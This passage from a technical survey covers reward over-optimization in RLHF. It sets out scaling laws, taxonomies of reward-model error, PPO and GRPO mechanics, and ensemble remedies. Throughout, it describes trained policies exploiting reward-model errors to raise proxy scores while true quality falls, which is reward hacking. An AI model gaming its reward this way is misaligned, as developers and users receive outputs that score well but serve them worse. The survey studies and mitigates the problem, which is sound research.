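Later experiments have found similar curves in other settings, including DPO. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

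### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

Their theory simplifies the problem to choosing from a large pool of replies. The gold rewards of the replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each reply suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers compare M pairs of replies without knowing which prompt will come. The policy then picks a suitable reply, staying within an average KL divergence of K from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain over the reference satisfies

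gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

One half of the proof limits what the KL budget can buy. Let g be the chosen reply's gold reward minus the mean. The reference policy chooses without regard to rewards, so under it g is normal, and the average of exp(t·g) is exp(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality states that the average of any function f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Setting f = t·g gives

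t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the bound as tight as possible, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The other half limits what the comparisons can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which at most 2pM suit the prompt on average. The data contain no information about any other reply, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, the largest g among the suitable replies that appear in the data, or zero if they are all below the mean. Now exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t·g) over these replies, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · average Z) is no larger than the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms gives

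t · gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2.

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same step gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The practical advice is to set K near log(pM), or near log M if p is not too small. A much smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a much larger one brings no further gain. This advice is only approximate. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that achieve a gain of the same form, but with log(1 + 2pM) replaced by log(p√(2M)), which is about half as large. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two expressions are 13.3 and 6.7 nats. Nobody can measure p directly either, and p = 0.01 would lower both figures by 4.6 nats. The advice is more useful for deciding how much to raise the budget as the dataset grows, with ten times as many comparisons justifying a further 1.2 to 2.3 nats.

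The returns on extra data diminish quickly. When the number of comparisons, M, limits the gain, raising the gain by 41% (a factor of √2) requires doubling log M, which means squaring M, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a million.

The theorem explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each reply by its average gold reward given the comparisons. Under any policy, the expected proxy reward then equals the expected gold reward, so optimizing the proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. This equality isn't guaranteed for a trained reward model, whose errors must cause the decline.

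### Testing the scaling law

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 replies from a fixed policy and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. They repeated this with tilting, which approximates the exact solution of the penalised objective by weighting each reply in proportion to exp(r/β).

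Half of the settings for the two smaller proxies used noisy labels, each drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model. This changed 33.6% of the labels, most often for pairs with similar gold scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that the curve A + B·√(log M) explains.

| Proxy | Labels changed | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | none | 0.992 | 0.991 |
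| 0.6B | 33.6% | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | none | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | 33.6% | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | none | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The abstract's R² range of 97% to 99% excludes the results with noisy labels. With a third of the labels changed, the gain still grew in much the same way. This agrees with the theory, in which random label errors reduce the achievable gain but don't stop it from growing with M. However, R² measures only how well the shape of the curve fits, so these figures don't show how much the noise reduced quality.

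The experiment clearly rules out a gain proportional to M or √M, which gave R² of 0.571 and 0.803 respectively for the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n. It separates √(log M) from log M much less clearly. The two fitted about equally well for the 0.6B proxy, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. √(log M) did better in the tests for the larger proxies with clean labels.

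Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 almost squares M, so the experiment could have directly tested whether the gain grows by a factor of √2. But the fitted curve has a free constant A, so it could fit just as well if the gain had grown by 10% or tripled.

Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout and increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from a wider variety of prompts. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see less benefit.

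### Limits of the method

Best-of-n and tilting choose among replies that the reference policy has already written, without training a policy. No weighting of 8,192 samples can move further than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, from equal weights. Policy training goes much further. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a learned reward and scored it with a separate gold model. The gold reward peaked at 27 nats with PPO, a gain of 1.20, and at 39 nats with GRPO, a gain of 1.27. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt. The scaling law may extend to such distances, but the experiment with best-of-n and tilting could not test it there.

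These figures also show why a KL limit doesn't carry over from one algorithm to another. A limit of 27 nats would suit PPO in this experiment but would stop GRPO too early. Gao and colleagues found a larger difference between PPO and best-of-n, with PPO needing far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

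The gold reward is itself a learned model in all of these studies, and a policy can exploit its errors too. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a comparison run trained directly on their gold reward model because they found that enough optimization could hack it. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, such as scoring long replies too highly, the gold score will keep rising while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. For both reasons, a gold model probably understates over-optimization.

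Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports best-of-n results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several reward models choosing among the sampled solutions. As n increased, the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell, so the decline in the gold-model experiments is not just caused by using one model to judge another.

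## Which kinds of reward error cause over-optimization

Only some kinds of reward model error cause the gold reward to fall. Errors that change at every query mostly slow training, but those that stay the same can steer the policy. The harm they do depends on how large they get and which outputs have them.

### Redrawn noise and fixed error

Suppose that people rate every output during training, and that each rating is the true quality plus a random slip. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm and an ancestor of PPO, samples an output y and moves the policy's parameters along ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. If the slip is η, the sample contributes

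∇ log π(y) · (r(y) + η) = ∇ log π(y) · r(y) + ∇ log π(y) · η.

The slip has mean zero whatever y is, so the last term averages to zero. The policy moves in the right direction on average, with more scatter. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for tasks with H steps and show that the noise adds at most

σ² · H · W² / (K · (1 − γ)²)

to the variance of the gradient estimate. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, K is the number of sampled trajectories, γ is the discount on later rewards, and W² measures how strongly single steps affect the gradient. Ten times as many trajectories make this bound ten times smaller.

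When a trained reward model scores an output wrongly, it gives that output the same wrong score every time. Timor and colleagues show that the squared error of the gradient estimate then has two parts, a variance that shrinks as K grows and a bias that doesn't depend on K.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between two equally good outputs with probability 0.5 each, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first. If the reward has noise with a standard deviation of one point, redrawn for each sample, the noise in each sample's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 10,000 samples reduces this to 0.005. But a reward model that always scores the first output one point too high adds 0.25 to the average gradient, however many samples there are, so the policy keeps moving toward the first output.

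Noise that varies each time a reply is judged can become a fixed error when a reward model is trained on it. An annotator who picks the worse reply by accident might pick the better one the next day, but a reward model trained on the accidental choice makes the same error every time it scores those replies. Even when the noise is redrawn for every score, best-of-n sampling doesn't average it out, because it scores each output only once.

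Timor and colleagues ask whether a fixed budget for human ratings used directly in training should buy accurate ratings or cheaper, noisier ones. If ratings for one trajectory cost c and have noise variance σ²(c), their bound is lowest where c · σ²(c) is lowest. Averaging three people's ratings triples the cost and divides the variance by three, so the product stays the same. But rating each trajectory once lets the budget cover more trajectories, which also reduces sampling variance, so single ratings are better if extra trajectories cost little to generate.

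### Independent errors with thin tails

A fixed error can still be harmless. Draw an output at random from the reference policy, and let G be its gold reward, E the reward model's error and S = G + E the proxy reward. Suppose G and E are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances σ² and τ². Gao and colleagues give a formula for the gold reward that one should expect from an output with score s:

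expected G given S = s is k · s, where k = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The derivation uses the difference G − kS, whose covariance with the score S is σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the mean of G − kS is zero at every score.

If signal and noise have equal variance, k is one half. If both standard deviations are 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 gains about 3.55 points of proxy reward and 1.77 points of gold reward. Best-of-10,000 gains 5.45 points of proxy reward and 2.72 of gold. On average, half of the proxy gain is error however many samples are drawn, but more optimization never makes the output worse on average. Halving every score would correct the overestimate without changing which output is selected.

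Gao and colleagues conclude that if this were the only kind of error, the gold reward would rise steadily with the proxy reward. Their measured curves rise and then fall, so either the errors have a different distribution or something else is wrong.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the favorable result to other distributions. Its Theorem 4 states that if G and E are both light-tailed and G has no upper limit, the expected gold reward of the optimal policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as β goes to zero. This is false unless G and E are also assumed to be independent, an assumption the paper lists elsewhere but leaves out of the theorem. For example, an error of −2G turns the proxy into −G, and optimizing it makes the outputs as bad as possible.

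The printed proof is circular, since it takes the limit of the expected gold reward to be infinite in order to show that it is. With independence, however, there is a short argument from the exact solution in the first section, at least when both tails are thinner than any exponential, as normal tails are. The optimal policy weights each output by

exp((G + E)/β) = exp(G/β) · exp(E/β).

The second factor does not depend on G, so at a given β the policy has the same distribution of gold rewards as one trained on a perfect reward model. The error only increases the KL divergence, doubling it in the equal-variance example.

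### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without limit as x increases. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then no matter how high the target M or how small the KL budget, some policy within the budget has an average score above M.

The reason is that enormous scores are not rare enough. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A policy can raise its average score by about 15 points by producing outputs that score above 1,000 just 1% of the time. It can also do so with higher scores less often, at a much lower KL cost:

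| Scores above | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability of a high score times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown. When the scores are 100 times higher, the policy can gain the same 15 points by producing them 1/100 as often, while the logarithm only rises from 16 to 25, so the KL divergence falls. If the probability of a score above x were exp(−x) instead, the logarithm would grow as fast as the score, and gaining 15 points would require about 15 nats however high the scores were.

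Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference has almost the same expected gold reward as the reference. The policies in the table therefore have a far higher expected proxy reward than the reference but almost the same expected gold reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove only that such policies exist, and expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

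Their Theorem 5 models optimization more simply, as keeping only the outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense), and the tail of the gold reward is sufficiently thinner, then the average gold reward of the kept outputs returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. For example, a score of 1,000 might be a gold reward of 0 plus an error of 1,000, or a gold reward of 4 plus an error of 996. With the 1/x³ tail, the smaller error is only about 1.6% more likely than the larger one, so the score gives almost no information about quality.

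If the error is independent of quality, the gold reward cannot fall below the reference average, whatever the error's distribution. A better output is always more likely to reach a given score, so favouring high scores can't favour bad outputs. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot without a KL penalty, its true reward ended far below its starting point, so independent error alone is unlikely to explain that result.

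Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they depend on quality than when they are independent of it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs an example of the strong form, in which the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors. The gold reward in this example is never negative and averages 1. In one version, outputs with a proxy reward above 20 have an average gold reward of about 0.0025, and this average approaches zero as the threshold rises. In this family of examples, the gold reward falls faster when the tail is thinner, so the weight of the tail is a poor guide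 to the harm when errors depend on quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

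These tests are reassuring about moderate optimization. But 16,000 samples provide little evidence about outputs that the reference policy produces once in a billion tries, and PPO can make such outputs common. The tests also measured the tail of the score, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, though Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap distorts the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

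Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "heavy tail" differently in *Best-of-Tails*. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many outputs score close to 1. They recommend picking the top-scoring output when such outputs are rare and choosing more cautiously when they are common. Their method estimates the tail separately for each prompt, and it beat fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. Its success isn't evidence that reward models have heavy-tailed errors in the other sense.

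### Errors that are larger where coverage is poor

If reward models are light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that are independent of quality are harmless, something else must explain the measured falls in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues say that errors seem to depend on quality in practice. They also say that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had heavier tails than the open models Kwa and colleagues tested.

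A fairly mild dependence is enough. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet outputs scoring above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74, while those scoring above 4 average only 0.32. Almost every very high score belongs to a mediocre output with a large error. (The paper says the average goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually goes to 1, because among the noisy outputs those with a gold reward near 1 need the smallest error. Either way, it stays bounded, whereas under independence it would grow forever.)

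Poor coverage creates this kind of dependence because outputs missing from the data are often both worse and harder to score. Suppose a catalogue has 100 covered items and 900 uncovered ones. Within each group, gold rewards and errors are normal and independent. The reference policy recommends covered items 90% of the time, and its average gold reward is −0.2.

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
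| Number of items | 100 | 900 |
| Mean gold reward | 0 | −2 |
| Standard deviation of gold reward | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of error | 0.2 | 2 |
| Highest proxy reward, on average | 2.56 | 5.18 |
| Gold reward of that item, on average | 2.46 | −0.56 |

The item with the highest score is almost always uncovered. Its gold reward of −0.56 is worse than the reference average and about three points worse than that of the top covered item. No error in this example is heavy-tailed or biased. The top score is misleading because many items are uncovered and their scores vary widely.

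Milder optimization does better. Suppose the catalogue is replaced with a language model that writes an endless variety of replies, 90% of them of the covered kind, and the other numbers stay the same. The average gold reward rises from −0.2 for a single reply to 1.3 for best-of-10 and 1.8 for best-of-100, then drops to 0.8 for best-of-1,000 and −0.4 for best-of-10,000. The winner among a few samples is usually a good covered reply, but a larger set is likely to include a badly overrated uncovered one.

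Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same contest between correct and incorrect answers. If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the wider spread wins as n grows, even if its mean is lower. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at around

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

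This formula leaves out how common each group is. For the covered and uncovered replies, it gives n ≈ 4, but a version that includes the groups' shares gives n ≈ 150.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each problem in a large set of mathematics and coding tasks. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a wider spread, which the paper takes as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent. However, a wider spread guarantees that best-of-n fails only when scores are normally distributed and n is very large, so it doesn't show that accuracy falls at the sample sizes people use. RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which accuracy fell especially often, provides more direct evidence. On the problems where accuracy fell, a rule that estimated the score distributions of correct and incorrect answers from the scores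 alone and stopped sampling early beat ordinary best-of-n.

Knowing the size of the errors would solve the problem in the catalogue example. The regression formula shrinks each uncovered item's score four-fifths of the way toward −2, so the top uncovered score falls from 5.18 to −0.56, while the top covered score falls only from 2.56 to 2.46. The best covered item then has the highest score. In practice, developers have to estimate which outputs are uncovered and how bad those outputs tend to be.

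### Bias towards a feature

A reward with a shortcut, such as extra points for length, makes the same error on many outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models such a reward as the sum of a true part and a spurious part, and shows that optimizing it can lower true quality.

A simple correlation between error and quality doesn't produce a rise and then a fall. If G and E are jointly normal with covariance c, the formula of Majka and El-Mhamdi says that, at high scores, each extra point of proxy reward goes with

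(σ² + c) / (σ² + τ² + 2c)

points of gold reward. They state the result only for errors that vary less than the gold reward, which guarantees a positive slope. For larger errors, the slope can be negative. With σ² = 1, τ² = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25. But then the proxy was negatively correlated with quality to begin with, and the gold reward falls from the start.

Quality can rise and then fall only if its relation to the feature changes along the way. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may infer that longer is better without limit. Let L be a reply's length in standard deviations from the average, normally distributed under the reference policy. Suppose the gold reward is L − L²/4, so that extra length helps up to L = 2 and then hurts. A reward model that can only fit a straight line to the reference policy's replies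 will learn a slope of 1.

The optimal policy for this proxy shifts the average length from 0 to m = 1/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The proxy gain is m, the gold gain is m − m²/4 and the KL divergence is m²/2. The gold gain peaks at one point when m = 2 and the divergence is 2 nats. By m = 4, at 8 nats, it is back to zero. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the gold gain is

d · (√2 − d/2),

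which has exactly the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n experiments. The match doesn't show that length caused their curves, since any feature with diminishing returns would give the same shape. But it does show that a single bias, with no random error at all, is enough to produce over-optimization.

More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but the slope would still be 1. A more flexible reward model could learn the curvature in the gold reward, but the data give little evidence of it, because the squared term changes the gold reward by less than 0.25 for most of the reference policy's replies. If the annotators overrate length, even a perfectly flexible model will learn their bias. Similarly, ten times as many Skywork comparisons from the same annotators would still favour lists. Comparisons in which the longer reply is worse would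 help more, as would comparisons between replies longer than any in the data.

Wahi points out that a proxy with a bias like this can already be badly wrong on outputs the reference policy often produces. Optimization can then exploit the error by making those outputs more common, so limiting the distance from the reference gives less protection.

### Errors among the highest-scored outputs

Optimization gives most weight to the outputs with the highest scores, so errors there should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work this out for a simplified case. The reference policy's gold rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the proxy reassigns them among outputs without changing their distribution. If g(u) is the gold reward of an output with proxy reward u, the optimal policy's expected gold reward is the average of g(u) with weights proportional to exp(u/β).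 The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference depends only on β, so different errors can be compared at the same KL divergence.

The next table applies this formula to two proxies, one that reverses the order of the best 10% of outputs and ranks the rest correctly, and one that ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses the order of the rest. The reference policy's expected gold reward is 0.50.

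| KL (nats) | Correct proxy | Top 10% reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

At 5 nats, only the order of the top outputs matters, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but at 1.3 nats, errors in the bottom 90% do far more harm than errors in the top 10%. Reversing the order of the top 10% causes over-optimization, in which the gold reward peaks and then falls, but the loss can never exceed 0.10. The paper's conclusion that over-optimization comes mainly from errors among the best outputs therefore holds for strong optimization but not in general. The model also covers only rewards that give equally good outputs equal scores, which excludes random errors and a bonus for length.

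Their experiments used rubrics as rewards. They refined each rubric by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished two replies, both from a good model or both from a better one. On medical questions, policies trained on rubrics refined with one pair of the better replies won 26.5% of comparisons against a strong opponent, compared with 22.4% for one pair of the good replies. The better pair also made the rubrics more accurate on high-quality replies (45.8% against 42.2%, counting ties as errors) and slightly less accurate on low-quality ones (66.7% against 67.9%). These results fit the theory, but among the rubrics refined with four pairs, the version with more diverse replies was less accurate on high-quality replies and still produced better policies, so accuracy on high-quality replies isn't the only thing that matters. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons, so its biases can't be detected from this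 experiment.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) studies which reward errors matter during gradual training. In the paper's simplified model, an output that scores below the policy's current average generally doesn't gain probability, so a wrong score in that range usually does no harm unless the output is actually one of the best. A wrong score on an output that the initial policy almost never produces also has little effect for a limited time. The strange reply with probability 10⁻¹² from the coverage section would be a danger to the exact solution, but a training run would probably never sample it. This protection weakens quickly, because the probability that counts as negligible in the proof shrinks exponentially with training time. A policy may also reach rare outputs through a series of more likely ones, for instance by making its replies a little longer at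 each step.

Some reward errors help training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre output is initially much more likely than the best one, policy-gradient training first moves almost all probability to it and then stalls, because the gradient is very small when the policy nearly always produces the same output. Shang and colleagues prove that this stall can be arbitrarily long. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 avoids it. Moderately overrating a bad output can cause the same kind of stall, even when the best output still has the highest score. Such an error slows learning but does not necessarily cause over-optimization.

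They used this analysis to improve the usual accuracy test for reward models, by not counting a wrong ranking as an error when all the worse replies score below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and measured the gains with a separate gold model. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable replies didn't consistently help, which suggests that harmless errors on rare outputs are not the main reason accuracy predicts the gains poorly. Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter. In *CriticHack*, it masked a visual reward model's errors on the cases that optimization made more common.

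## PPO: training against the reward model's scores

In PPO, the policy generates the outputs that the reward model scores, so as training changes the policy, it also changes which of the reward model's errors matter.

### One PPO update

An update starts with a batch of contexts. The current policy writes an output for each one, and the reward model gives every finished output a single score. PPO credits this score to the last token and gives the earlier tokens zero. It then adds a charge to each token's reward for moving away from the reference policy:

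−β · log(π(token) / ref(token)).

Both probabilities depend on the context and the tokens so far. Over a whole output, the per-token penalty terms add up on average to −β times the KL divergence.

A second network, the value network, predicts how much reward is still to come at any point in an unfinished output. Let r_t be the reward at token t and V_t the prediction just before that token. With no discount on later rewards, the prediction error at token t is

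δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t.

The token's advantage adds later errors to this one, with weights that shrink by a factor c:

A_t = δ_t + c·δ_{t+1} + c²·δ_{t+2} + …

If c = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the remaining reward minus V_t. A smaller c makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the value network. Wang and colleagues used c = 0.95 in their PPO runs.

For example, suppose a recommender names a film with three codes, the reward model scores the film at 2.0, and β = 0.1. With c = 1, the advantages are as follows.

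| | Log-ratio to reference | Reward | Predicted remaining reward | Actual remaining reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.50 | 1.85 | +0.35 |
| Second code | −0.2 | +0.02 | 1.60 | 1.90 | +0.30 |
| Third code | 1.2 | −0.12 + 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.88 | −0.22 |

The film did better than the value network predicted at the start, so PPO makes the first two codes more likely. It makes the third less likely, because the first two codes had already raised the prediction to 2.10.

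The last step changes the policy. Let ρ be a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip moves any ρ outside the range to its nearest end. With the common choice ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 20% more likely, and one with a negative advantage brings none once it is 20% less likely. The value network then trains on the rewards that arrived, and the new policy writes the next batch.

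Clipping restrains each update but not the total change over a run, because each update compares the policy only with the version just before it. A token that becomes 20% more likely in each of 50 updates ends up about 9,100 times as likely, which would raise its probability from 0.001% to about 9%.

GRPO replaces the value network with a group average. It draws several outputs for the same context (16 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues) and gives each one the advantage

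(score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in an output gets the same advantage, and the clipped ratio works as before. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2 and 3 (−1.22, 0 and +1.22). Nearly equal scores therefore no longer slow learning, but if the small differences between them are errors, GRPO learns from those errors as strongly as it would from large differences.

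### The loop into untested outputs

Suppose the policy occasionally writes a kind of reply that was rare in the reward model's training data. The reward model scores some of these replies too high and others too low. An update makes the overrated ones more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and the value network learns to predict high scores for the tokens that lead to them. The errors may average zero over all unfamiliar replies, but they average above zero over the replies the policy ends up writing, and the training loop collects no new human judgments to correct them.

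Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tracked this process by training a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They called a reply unsupported if it contained a token to which this model gave almost no probability. The share of unsupported replies rose during PPO. They then paired the policy's replies with the initial model's replies to the same prompts and checked whether the reward model and the gold model scored the same one higher. Over three runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported replies, but only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones.

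The main text gives only the run with the widest gap, 75.9% against 58.1%. The averages over the three runs are 74.1% and 59.8%. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference, because unsupported replies were more common late in training, when PPO had already selected for replies that the reward model overrates.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found further evidence by comparing reward models that differed only in their random seeds, training 25 for each task and model size. On held-out summaries, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. The models' rankings diverged further as PPO went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Although the preference data determined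 how to score familiar summaries, they did not determine how to score the ones the policy moved towards.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty weakens this loop. In the exact solution, overrating a reply by one point multiplies its weight by exp(1/β). This factor is 148 at β = 0.2 but about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01, so a large β can limit the effect of a moderate error. But a reply that is truly one point better gets the same factor, so the penalty suppresses improvements as much as errors. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acted like early stopping. If the errors are heavy-tailed, even a strict limit on KL divergence may not keep their effect small.

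The penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, while the reward model's reliability depends on how close a reply is to its training data. As Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the replies in preference data usually come from other models. The penalty can therefore discourage a style of reply that the reward model scores accurately, because the reference policy rarely uses that style.

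Wang and colleagues call the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far the policy can follow a faulty score but doesn't correct the score. They note that some recent projects have trained reasoning models without it. One of those projects used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than learned ones, so its success is weak evidence that developers can drop the penalty when the reward is learned.

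### Distrusting uncertain scores

The most common repair is to give less credit to scores that are likely to be wrong. One way to find these scores is to train an ensemble, which is a set of k reward models that differ in their random seeds, and see where they disagree. Three rules for combining their scores R₁, …, R_k are

mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

mean minus weighted variance: mean − w · variance,

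where w sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. Suppose five reward models score two replies, and one of the models badly overrates the second:

| | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Second reply | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 7.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

The mean favours the second reply, and the two more conservative rules favour the first.

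These two rules need scores on a common scale. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, so one reward model may give every reply the lowest score because its scores are lower overall. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Thomas Coste and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimization in language models. Coste and colleagues copied the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. The researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the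 labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same labels but with different starting weights in the last layer and a different order of examples.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, the two conservative rules never over-optimized, and the mean over-optimized only with noisy labels. The ensembles beat the average single reward model in final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The clean-label runs are a weak test of over-optimization, because Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce in best-of-n without label noise.

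The 75% gain also sounds larger than it was, because a percentage gain in gold reward depends on where the scale has its zero. Win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and the 44-million-parameter reward models, an ensemble chose a reply with a higher gold score than a single model did on about 58% of prompts. This figure was nearly the same for all three rules, so most of the benefit in best-of-n came from averaging rather than caution.

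The conservative rules mattered more in PPO. With noisy labels and the largest reward models, policies trained on the mean won 56.2% of comparisons against policies trained on a single model, and policies trained with the variance penalty won 63.1%. The conservative rules reduced over-optimization without any KL penalty, and adding one with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, eliminating over-optimization required β = 0.2, twenty times as much, which significantly lowered the policy's final gold reward.

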